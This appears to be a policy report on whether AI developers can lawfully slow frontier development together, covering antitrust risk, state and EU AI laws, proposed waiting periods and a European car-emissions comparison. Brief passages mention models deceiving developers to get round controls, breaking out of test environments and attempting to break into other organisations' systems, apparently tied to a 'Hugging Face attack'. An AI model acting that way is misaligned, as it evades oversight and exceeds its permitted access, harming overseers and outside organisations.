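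The damages are hard to predict. If a slowdown reduced the value of 10 million subscriptions by $1 a month each, the loss over a year would be $120 million, which a court would triple to $360 million. The companies could afford that, though each might be liable for the whole sum. To prove even a $1 loss, the subscribers would have to show how good the models would have been without an agreement. An injunction could do more to stop pacing than damages, since it could end coordination altogether. As far as is publicly known, no judge has ruled on whether the case can proceed.

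The suit may discourage coordination whatever the result. If a public request for legal permission can be used as evidence against a company, a cautious general counsel will advise executives to stop discussing pace in public. Companies would then know less about their rivals' intentions, making it harder for any of them to slow down and expect the others to do the same.

### The exemption dispute

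Amodei wanted the US government to mediate safety discussions between developers. At a minimum, he wrote, it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

The Trump administration's first response was hostile. On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, said that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for protection from challengers. "Everyone should be deeply suspicious about this", he said (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving his personal opinion and said that the president would set AI policy.

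Three weeks later the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", business slang for keeping competitors out. By then the companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Koenig describes a broad exemption from antitrust liability that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. Amodei had publicly asked for far less: a waiver for conversations, which would let companies discuss slowing down but would not necessarily protect them if they then slowed down together.

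Some antitrust experts and smaller AI companies think no exemption is necessary, because existing law already lets companies cooperate to prevent a catastrophe. Several of the experts cited an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share cybersecurity information. Lehane also said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't need a waiver to talk about safety. They are probably right about that kind of cooperation, because a company that warns its rivals about a new way of breaking out of a test environment helps them make better products. But the cybersecurity statement doesn't cover an agreement that every company will release its next model six months later, which is the harder part of Amodei's question.

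Ferguson's complaint about barriers to entry is fair for some kinds of limit but not others. A perplexity ceiling would make the leaders wait at the limit while everyone else caught up, and a speed limit that applied only to the largest companies would also help challengers. But if every company had to wait equally long between generations of models, the leaders would keep their lead.

But even a limit that helps challengers would reduce competition among the leaders, who could profit from that. Who chooses the limit is also in dispute. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Felstead shares much of this suspicion. He opposes a general exemption and wants a narrow one, with conditions that stop companies using safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Congress could,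 for example, require the companies to publish their terms, admit a government observer to their meetings and apply for renewal every year. Gomez's objection would be much weaker if a public body also set the limits.

### What an unenforceable agreement is worth

American courts generally will not enforce a contract whose terms violate the Sherman Act. For example, five developers could sign a pacing agreement under which each puts down a $5 billion deposit that it loses if it starts a training run early. If one started early and the other four claimed its deposit, that developer could argue that the agreement was an illegal restriction of output. If the court agreed, the developer would keep its deposit, and the agreement would be no more enforceable than a voluntary promise. Arbitration would not reliably solve this problem, because a court can refuse to enforce an award that would put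 an illegal agreement into effect.

An agreement can survive without courts if the parties care enough about future cooperation, as the repeated game between two developers showed. Antitrust liability makes this harder too. Suppose the risk of lawsuits takes an average of 1 off the payoff of 3 that each company gets while both hold back, and that the risk ends when they resume racing. Holding back is then worth 2, and the weight that a company must give the next period's payoff for the agreement to last rises from 0.5 to (5 − 2)/(5 − 1) = 0.75. If the risk takes off 2, holding back is worth no more than racing, and the agreement will fail whatever weight the companies give to future payoffs.

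The legal risk also gives a respectable excuse to any company that wants to leave a pacing agreement. The company can say that its lawyers insisted, an explanation that was useful to banks leaving a climate alliance under antitrust pressure. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the company left because of the legal risk or because it was tired of waiting.

Legal risk can also make an agreement less demanding before anyone signs it. Lawyers will strike out dates, thresholds and penalties because those terms make it look like a cartel, and may leave only a vague promise to take safety seriously.

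### Designs that avoid the problem

Shared testing carries much less antitrust risk. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint safety tests, information sharing and pooled resources could reduce the dangers of AI, though fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies even from these. Holland & Knight distinguishes agreeing to slow down together from lawfully investing in joint safety research while each company chooses its own timetable. Such research can help companies learn when a model is dangerous, but each remains free to build it.

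The companies could also coordinate without an agreement. OpenAI published its perplexity figures on its own initiative. If Anthropic and Google did the same, each company could announce its own ceiling and raise it if a rival pulled ahead. This is lawful as long as each company really decides alone. Embedded evaluators could make the figures more believable. But no company could hold another to its ceiling, so the ceilings would still be unilateral pledges, made with better information.

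The antitrust authorities could help by explaining how they would treat such arrangements. An earlier Lawfare article proposed that the Justice Department and the FTC commit to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. The two agencies have since opened a public inquiry into guidance on cooperation between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect AI safety work. Guidance would make a federal enforcement case less likely, but it wouldn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so the *Buist* plaintiffs could have sued anyway.

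Congress could pass an exemption that protects companies from all of these antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against such claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. Under a similar law for AI, developers could write penalties into a binding contract and ask a court to enforce them, but each developer could still refuse to sign or renew it.

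A government mandate removes even that choice. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a given capability threshold, a company that stopped would be obeying the law, which Felstead notes is plainly not a conspiracy. Writing in June, he called a mandate the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Amodei has since published an outline for legislation, and the Democrats won control of Congress in November, but President Trump still opposes broad restrictions on AI. Under a mandate, the companies would rely on Congress, rather than on one another's promises, to keep the threshold where it was when a model that could earn billions was about to cross it.

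## Binding AI laws and how firmly they have held

None of the main European and US AI laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois make the largest developers assess the risks of their models, disclose some of what they find and report serious incidents. A company that complies can start training its next model whenever it likes, so nobody knows how long a binding speed limit on AI would last. But the laws do show how governments treat binding duties on AI companies that become expensive or unpopular, and governments have already cut back several such duties.

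### The order that lasted 15 months

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to report the results of their safety tests and how they protected the model's weights from theft.

Biden's order required no vote in Congress to issue or revoke, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never finalized it. The binding order lasted just under 15 months, while Anthropic's non-binding promise to pause lasted 29 months, or 13 if its first escape clause counts as the end.

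The order ended because Trump had campaigned on repealing it, not because of pressure from competitors. He would probably have repealed it even if every developer had been happy to report. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations survived because California later used it to decide which models its own law covers.

### Europe's two timetables

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on different dates. Those for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. Developers of the most capable models must test them for large-scale risks, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the European market. This power could delay a release, but it does much less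 to limit a model that a company keeps to itself and uses to build the next one.

The Act's other large group of duties covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire or lend to. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had to agree, and the change came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The package also tightened the law by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

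Weakening the Act took about eight months and the consent of three institutions, while weakening the American order took one signature. Even so, the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties before any company had to comply with them. The Commission said, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Businesses had also lobbied hard for more time, and either reason could have been enough to cause the delay.

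The Omnibus did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models, even though they fall on some of the richest and best-connected companies in the world. One likely explanation is that these duties required little new work, since the leading developers already tested their models and published safety policies. The high-risk duties, by contrast, apply to thousands of businesses, many of which would have had to start from nothing.

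### What the states gave up before their laws took effect

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53, which does not include that ban.

SB 53 had also lost some of its terms by then. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. Later amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. They also let companies send confidential summaries of their risk assessments of internally used models to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of making the assessments public. This matters for pacing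 because internally used models could speed up a company's research. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to amend it. New York governors often bargain this way, because their power to veto bills gives them leverage. The amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to California's, removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also moved the effective date from 90 days after signature to 1 January 2027. New York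 kept some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days.

In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, which requires the audits that California had dropped. Anthropic supported all three state laws, according to Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Its support could mean that the company cares about safety, that the laws require little of it, or both.

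### Washington against the states

Congress can also override, or "preempt", state laws. The first serious attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. None of these steps is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues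 that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Colorado still weakened its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by high-risk systems rather than with frontier models. The state had already postponed the law once, and Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both challenged it in court. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that focused on giving people notice. The privacy group complained that it left out many of the original safety and testing requirements. The threat of preemption apparently helped weaken the law, even though nobody had managed to preempt it.

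| Rule | What happened to it | Who had to agree | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked | The president | 15 months after signature |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Postponed by 12 to 16 months | Commission, Parliament and member states | Days before most of them began |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | No postponement | The same three | 16 months after they began |
| California's SB 53 | Softened as a bill, no known weakening since | Legislature and governor | 14 months after signature |
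| New York's RAISE Act | Ban removed, fines cut, start postponed | Legislature and governor | Before it took effect |
| Colorado's AI Act | Postponed, then replaced | Legislature and governor | Before it took effect |

Apart from the executive order, every rule that was weakened or revoked met that fate before anyone had to comply with it. Companies have the most to gain from lobbying at that stage, because they have not yet paid for the staff and procedures that compliance requires. The surviving laws are also very new, and legislators had already removed the terms that companies most wanted to avoid.

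### A rule that the company writes for itself

SB 53 makes a company's own safety policy enforceable but lets the company decide how strict it is. The law applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it has chosen to apply at those thresholds, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. A company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can enforce, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

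The company can also change the framework. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval, and the law sets no standard for the justification. Suppose a framework forbids the internal use of any model that passes a certain hacking test, and a new model passes it on 1 March. Using the model would then break the law, but the company could raise the threshold on 2 March, use the model in compliance with the changed framework, and wait until 1 April to publish the change.

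SB 53 still improves on an ordinary pledge. A company may not make materially false statements about whether it is following its framework, or punish employees with safety responsibilities for reporting violations to the authorities. Outsiders can also date each change to the framework and read the company's reasons for it. As Anthropic wrote, commitments under the law "can't be abandoned quietly", though a company can still drop them if it does so publicly.

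Anthropic has gone further and separated the enforceable text from its main safety policy. Shortly before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that may go beyond or differ from the legal requirements. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* states that separate documents will deal with regulations that require more than the policy covers. Mowshowitz takes this to mean that Anthropic will make one submission for the law and another "for real".

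Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. The promise was part of its voluntary policy, so SB 53 did not oblige Anthropic to keep it. Moving the promise into the compliance framework would not have prevented the withdrawal, because SB 53 only requires a company that amends its framework to publish the new version and its reasons, and Anthropic published both when it changed its policy.

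A company can have innocent reasons for keeping two documents. A single compliance framework can serve several governments, and the company can set ambitious goals more freely if it won't be fined for missing them. But that second reason implies that enforcement made the enforceable promise shallower. Lawyers will put into the legal document what they are confident the company can do and leave the rest in the voluntary one. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 formalises "achievable" practices that responsible developers already follow. Downs and colleagues found the same selection problem in treaties, but here it occurs within a single company.

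A voluntary policy can also affect the law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's and that these became a foundation for regulation. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, SB 53 will enforce the weaker versions.

California has hardly tested the penalty. In September 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI may have violated SB 53 by not publishing risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). When the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, his main claims were older and broader. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes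 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes allegations that OpenAI deceived the public and had become a public nuisance, a legal term for a business or activity that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

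SB 53 also does not clearly cover the Hugging Face attack. Most of the incidents that developers must report under the law involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, which starts at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but lawyers could argue about whether the attack qualifies. In August OpenAI itself asked California to amend the law so that developers would have to monitor models in training and testing for attempts to break into other organisations' systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had opposed California's earlier bill in 2024.

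### What the largest fines would cost

The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, or €15 million if that is more. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). On annual turnover of $65 billion, the largest EU fine would be $1.95 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. SB 53's maximum of $1 million would be about eight minutes' revenue, and the $10 million in the earlier draft would have been less than an hour and a half's.

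Suppose one of these laws did require a company to wait 60 days before releasing a model, and the model would add 10% to annual revenue of $65 billion. Releasing it without waiting would bring in an extra $1.07 billion. The EU's maximum fine would deter a company that thought it had at least a 55% chance of paying it. California would have to prove more than a thousand separate violations to fine the company that much. The extra revenue isn't all profit, so a smaller fine might be enough to deter the company, but it might also value its lead over rivals more than the revenue.

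Fast growth weakens the European cap too. If a company's revenue has tripled since the previous financial year, a fine of 3% of that year's revenue equals 1% of its current annual revenue, or less than four days' worth. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed linking penalties to global revenue and raising them for repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*.

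An order to stop can cost much more than these fines. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* mentions that in June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion that earned a third of it from the suspended models would lose about $1.2 billion in three weeks. So a government can temporarily hold back a frontier model without a law on pacing. But a restriction that depends on officials' discretion can end as suddenly as it began, and developers can't plan around it.

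### Laws that would set a pace

On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it if it was unsafe. Evaluators would work inside each frontier company. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models.

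The speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer that had built a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future ones. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could extend it considerably, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*. In a passage quoted in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a small-scale trial of the idea.

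If a generation of models takes four months to build, a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce a company's output from three generations a year to about two. If AI systems eventually cut the building time to almost nothing, the same wait would limit the company to between four and six generations a year. That would prevent a runaway acceleration, but output could still double or triple from its level when the law began. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, makes a similar objection in an interview quoted by Common Dreams, where he calls the proposed waits "too fast". The agency could respond by lengthening the wait, and the safety thresholds could limit how much each generation improves.

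The word "significantly" would also need a definition. A developer could release ten small improvements, none of them significant alone, and use each one to build the next without waiting. An agency could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that went through a full wait. The agency would then need someone inside the company to check which models were doing the research, so the speed limit depends on the embedded evaluators.

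If Congress wrote the 60-day minimum into a statute and let the agency only extend it, an agency under pressure could cancel an extension but not shorten the minimum. That would protect the minimum better than SB 53 protects a company's framework, although the agency could still decline to enforce the minimum.

Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for much less six weeks earlier. The company had privately shown members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek a block, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. The draft contained no waiting period. Anthony Cimino,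 who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied to critics that ideas such as pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become law. Mowshowitz, who reprints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unimpressed, because lawmakers tend to treat a company's draft as the starting point for bargaining.

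Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Because the pause has no end date and would lift only once those regulations exist, even opponents of regulation would have a reason to help write them. This is unusual, since delay favours the companies under most laws. But the pressure could also produce weak regulations, since passing almost any comprehensive set might be enough to restart development.

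No international agreement limits the pace of AI. Amodei wants the United States to try to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export restrictions, and the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Britain has reportedly proposed an AI compact through the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. G20 declarations have no legal force, so a compact would restrain a company only if the company's government made the terms law. It could still help if it led several governments to pass similar waiting periods at about the same time, since each could then tell its companies that foreign rivals were waiting too.

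### China, capture and rules that go out of date

The most common objection to slowing AI development by law is that China would catch up. In the example of a four-month cycle, a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce a company's progress in a year to about what it used to make in seven or eight months. A Chinese rival that kept to the old pace would gain four or five months a year, so a one-year lead would last between two and three years. The lead would probably shrink more slowly than this, because rivals that learn from the leaders' models would slow down too.

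Amodei accepts part of the objection, which is why he rejects a full pause. He argues that the United States has room for a limited delay because it is ahead and can slow China down in other ways, chiefly by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. But chip controls have proved easy to loosen. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. Members of both parties now want Congress to use the annual defence bill to set stricter controls, which a president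 could not relax alone.

Other critics fear that the companies would capture their regulator and make it serve them instead of the public. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so regulators who approve models one at a time would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This could happen under Anthropic's draft bill, which would let developers choose and pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. A fixed waiting period is harder to capture than an approval because the regulator doesn't have to judge whether a model is safe, though it would still have to judge which models were significant enough to wait.

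Amodei's own record gives some support to the objection about outdated rules. In 2025 he favoured laws that required only transparency because, he argued, legislators couldn't yet know what to regulate. By June 2026 he wanted aircraft-style regulation, with compulsory tests and a power to block releases, and five months later he added a speed limit to his proposals. A detailed law from 2023 would probably have missed the dangers that worry him now. To address this problem, SB 53 requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

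Overriding state law makes the problem worse. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican drafted in the House of Representatives in June 2026, would have stopped states from regulating some of the same matters for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected at a debate that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). Industry representatives reply that companies need one set of rules for the whole country. A federal minimum would give them part of what they want, and the states could still respond to new dangers.

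No rule can be easy to strengthen and impossible to weaken. An agency that can update a threshold within a month can also raise it that quickly when a company complains. For the waiting period, Amodei suggests writing the minimum into statute and letting an agency only add to it. This is a reasonable compromise, though a badly designed minimum would be hard to remove.

### The Congress that meets in January 2027

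Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so they will need at least four Republicans there. Trump can also veto whatever passes, as Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out. He has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces". Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats have.

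The FRONTIER Act, the bill most likely to pass, would not limit the pace of AI development either. Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is rewriting it to override only state laws weaker than its own terms. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, but no waiting period. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted the changes. The audits could still help make a later waiting period enforceable, since a regulator can't enforce one without knowing which models are helping to build their successors.

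States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and on 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress to address national and international risks but leave states room to protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. That division would leave frontier safety mostly to Washington. If the federal government does nothing, California could add a waiting period to SB 53 without the president's approval. The change would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. The companies could then challenge it in court, lobby the state to soften it or ask Congress to override it.

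## European carmakers: from a voluntary emissions target to a law

The AI laws are too new to show whether enforcement makes restraint last, but European carmakers have been subject to both voluntary and legally binding commitments. From 1998 to 2008 they had a joint voluntary target for new cars' carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions, and since 2012 an EU law has set a target for each company. Both arrangements covered nearly the whole industry, but only the law provided for fines, so the comparison comes closer than any in AI to showing what enforcement adds when coverage is already wide.

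### The promise of 1998

EU leaders wanted new cars to emit an average of 120 grams of CO2 per kilometre by 2005, or 2010 at the latest. In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised an average of 140 grams by 2008, a cut of 25% from the 1995 average of 186, according to DieselNet's *EU*. The Japanese and Korean associations then promised the same average by 2009. The companies behind these promises accounted for about 90% of EU sales.

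The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* set out the terms of ACEA's commitment but had no legal force. ACEA was to aim for 165 to 170 grams by 2003, and it would monitor progress jointly with the Commission. If the assumptions behind the commitment proved wrong, they would agree on adjustments "in good faith". If ACEA missed the target, the Commission intended to propose a law, unless it was satisfied that the causes were beyond the carmakers' control.

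The target was an average across all of ACEA's members, and the recommendation did not divide it among them. If a company with 10% of the members' sales cut its own average by 10 grams, the joint average fell by only 1 gram. The company paid the whole cost while its rivals got most of the credit, which is a free-rider problem. A maker of small cars that was already below 140 grams could reasonably think it had done its share, while a maker of large cars might never reach 140 and had no target of its own to meet.

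Each member did have one task of its own, to put models emitting 120 grams or less on sale by 2000. But a company could do this with a car that few people bought. The threat of a law did not solve the problem either, since a law would apply equally to all companies, whether or not they had made an effort.

In February 2007, before the deadline, the Commission carried out its threat and announced that it would propose compulsory limits. It acknowledged some progress towards 140 grams but concluded that the EU would not reach its own goal of 120, by then due in 2012, without further measures. The campaign group Transport & Environment had already judged the promise off track in a briefing from the period, *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars*.

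### A target and a fine for each company

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) set an average of 130 grams for all new cars and gave each manufacturer its own share of the work. A company's target depended on the average mass of its cars, M, in kilograms:

target = 130 + 0.0457 × (M − 1,372)

A company whose cars averaged 1,572 kg could therefore emit about 139 grams, while one averaging 1,172 kg could emit about 121. This defined each company's obligation, but it also weakened the incentive to build lighter cars, because cutting the average weight by 100 kg tightened a company's target by 4.6 grams.

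The fine rose with each gram over the target. Through 2018, a company paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each one after that. Since 2019, the fine has been €95 per car for every gram. A company that sold 1 million cars and exceeded the target by 5 grams would have paid €235 million in 2015 and €475 million in 2019. The early fines were much lower for companies that narrowly missed the target. For an overshoot of 1 gram, the same company would have paid €5 million in 2015 and €95 million in 2019.

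Legislators softened the law in other ways before they passed it. The Commission had wanted 130 grams by 2012, but in 2008 France and Germany, which both had large car industries, agreed on a slower timetable. Only the cleanest 65% of each company's cars counted in 2012, and all counted from 2015. The European Parliament explained that it and the member states wanted to give the industry time to adjust its production cycles. Very clean cars also counted more than once in the first few years, and small manufacturers could apply for easier targets.

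Companies could pool their cars and comply as a group. Fiat Chrysler, for example, later paid Tesla to count Tesla's electric cars with its own. Pooling gives a company a reason to do better than its target, since it can sell the surplus to a rival. The law also specifies what competitors may discuss when they form a pool: their average emissions, their targets and the number of cars they have registered. AI developers have no similar guide to what they may discuss with one another about pace.

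### Emissions before and after

The European Environment Agency's official averages for new cars, rounded to the nearest gram, show a clear break.

| Years | Commitment | Grams of CO2 per kilometre, year by year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | Voluntary promise | 172, 170, 167, 166, 163, 162, 161, 159 |
| 2008–2011 | Promise ends, law on its way, no fines | 154, 146, 140, 136 |
| 2012–2015 | Law phased in | 132, 127, 123, 120 |
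| 2016–2019 | Same target, already met | 118, 119, 121, 122 |
| 2020 | New target of 95 grams | 108 |

The average fell by about 2 grams a year from 2000 to 2007 and by about 5 a year from 2007 to 2015. In 2003 it was 166, within ACEA's interim range, so success still looked possible, but reaching 140 by 2008 would have required a cut of more than 5 grams a year. The 2008 average was 154. Under the law, the industry got below 130 in 2013, two years early.

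The fall in emissions may have had causes other than enforcement. Average emissions fell by 39 grams between 2007 and 2015, and 23 grams of that drop came by 2011, before anyone could be fined. Oil prices reached a record in mid-2008, and a deep recession followed. France began taxing high-emission cars and subsidising low-emission ones in January 2008, and in 2009 several governments paid drivers to scrap old cars, which led many to buy small replacements. Some of the fall probably also came from carmakers preparing for the law, since they take years to design a car and knew by early 2007 that limits were coming.

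Fuel prices are unlikely to explain most of it. Klier and Linn (2013), in *Fuel Prices and New Vehicle Fuel Economy*, examined car registrations in the eight largest European markets from 2002 to 2007, controlling for policies and buyers' tastes. They found that higher fuel prices led people to buy more economical cars, but much less so than in the United States. Even a large price rise would have had a relatively small effect on the European average.

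If anything, accounting for the shift to diesel makes the law look better compared with the voluntary promise. Diesel cars usually emit less CO2 than similar petrol cars, and their share of sales rose from about a quarter in 1998 to more than half in 2007. Most of this shift happened under the voluntary promise, so carmakers would have missed the 140-gram target by more without the shift. Diesel's share rose little after 2007, while emissions fell faster.

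Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, tried to isolate the law's effect using data on car sales from 1998 to 2011. He estimated that carmakers responded by cutting official emissions by 14%. They did so by adding technology and by gaming the emissions test, so part of the fall occurred only in the laboratory. Selling a different mix of cars or making them smaller contributed very little. A recession or higher petrol prices would mainly have changed which cars people bought, so this finding supports the view that the law caused much of the fall.

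Emissions after 2015 are further evidence of the law's influence. With the industry's target met and no tighter one until 2020, average emissions stopped falling and then rose for three years, as buyers turned to sport utility vehicles and away from diesel after Volkswagen's cheating scandal. In 2020, when the 95-gram target took effect, the average dropped by 12% in a single year. Larger government subsidies for electric cars helped that year, but carmakers also had a strong reason to wait until 2020 to sell them in large numbers. The fines seem to have made companies meet the target on time but given them little reason to go further.

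### The laboratory and the road

The voluntary promise and the law both relied on the same kind of laboratory test, in which a car follows a fixed driving cycle on rollers. Manufacturers could legally choose favourable conditions, such as a warm laboratory and tyres with low resistance. The test also left out air conditioning, which drivers use on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that helped expose Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, compared official figures with the fuel drivers used. *From Laboratory to Road* (2017) found that real emissions from new cars were about 9% above the official figure in 2001 and 42% above it in 2016. The group's earlier studies put the gap at more than 20% for 2011.

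From 2001 to 2016, official emissions fell by 30%, from 170 grams to 118. If these gaps are applied to the official averages, emissions on the road fell by only about 9%, from 185 grams to 168. For 2011 the same calculation gives between 164 and 170 grams, depending on which study's gap is used. So emissions on the road may hardly have fallen during the years when the fines took effect. The calculation is rough because the drivers who record their fuel use aren't a random sample, but the gap is too large for that sampling problem to explain most of it.

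The gap between laboratory and real-world emissions was already growing before the law, and fines on individual companies gave them more reason to widen it. Once the fine was €95 per gram for each car, taking 5 grams off the laboratory figure for a million cars could save a company as much as €475 million, even if the cars burned no less fuel. Legislators knew of this weakness, and the 2009 law required the Commission to review the test by 2014 so that it would "reflect adequately the real CO2 emissions behaviour of cars". A more demanding test arrived in September 2017, more than eight years after the law.

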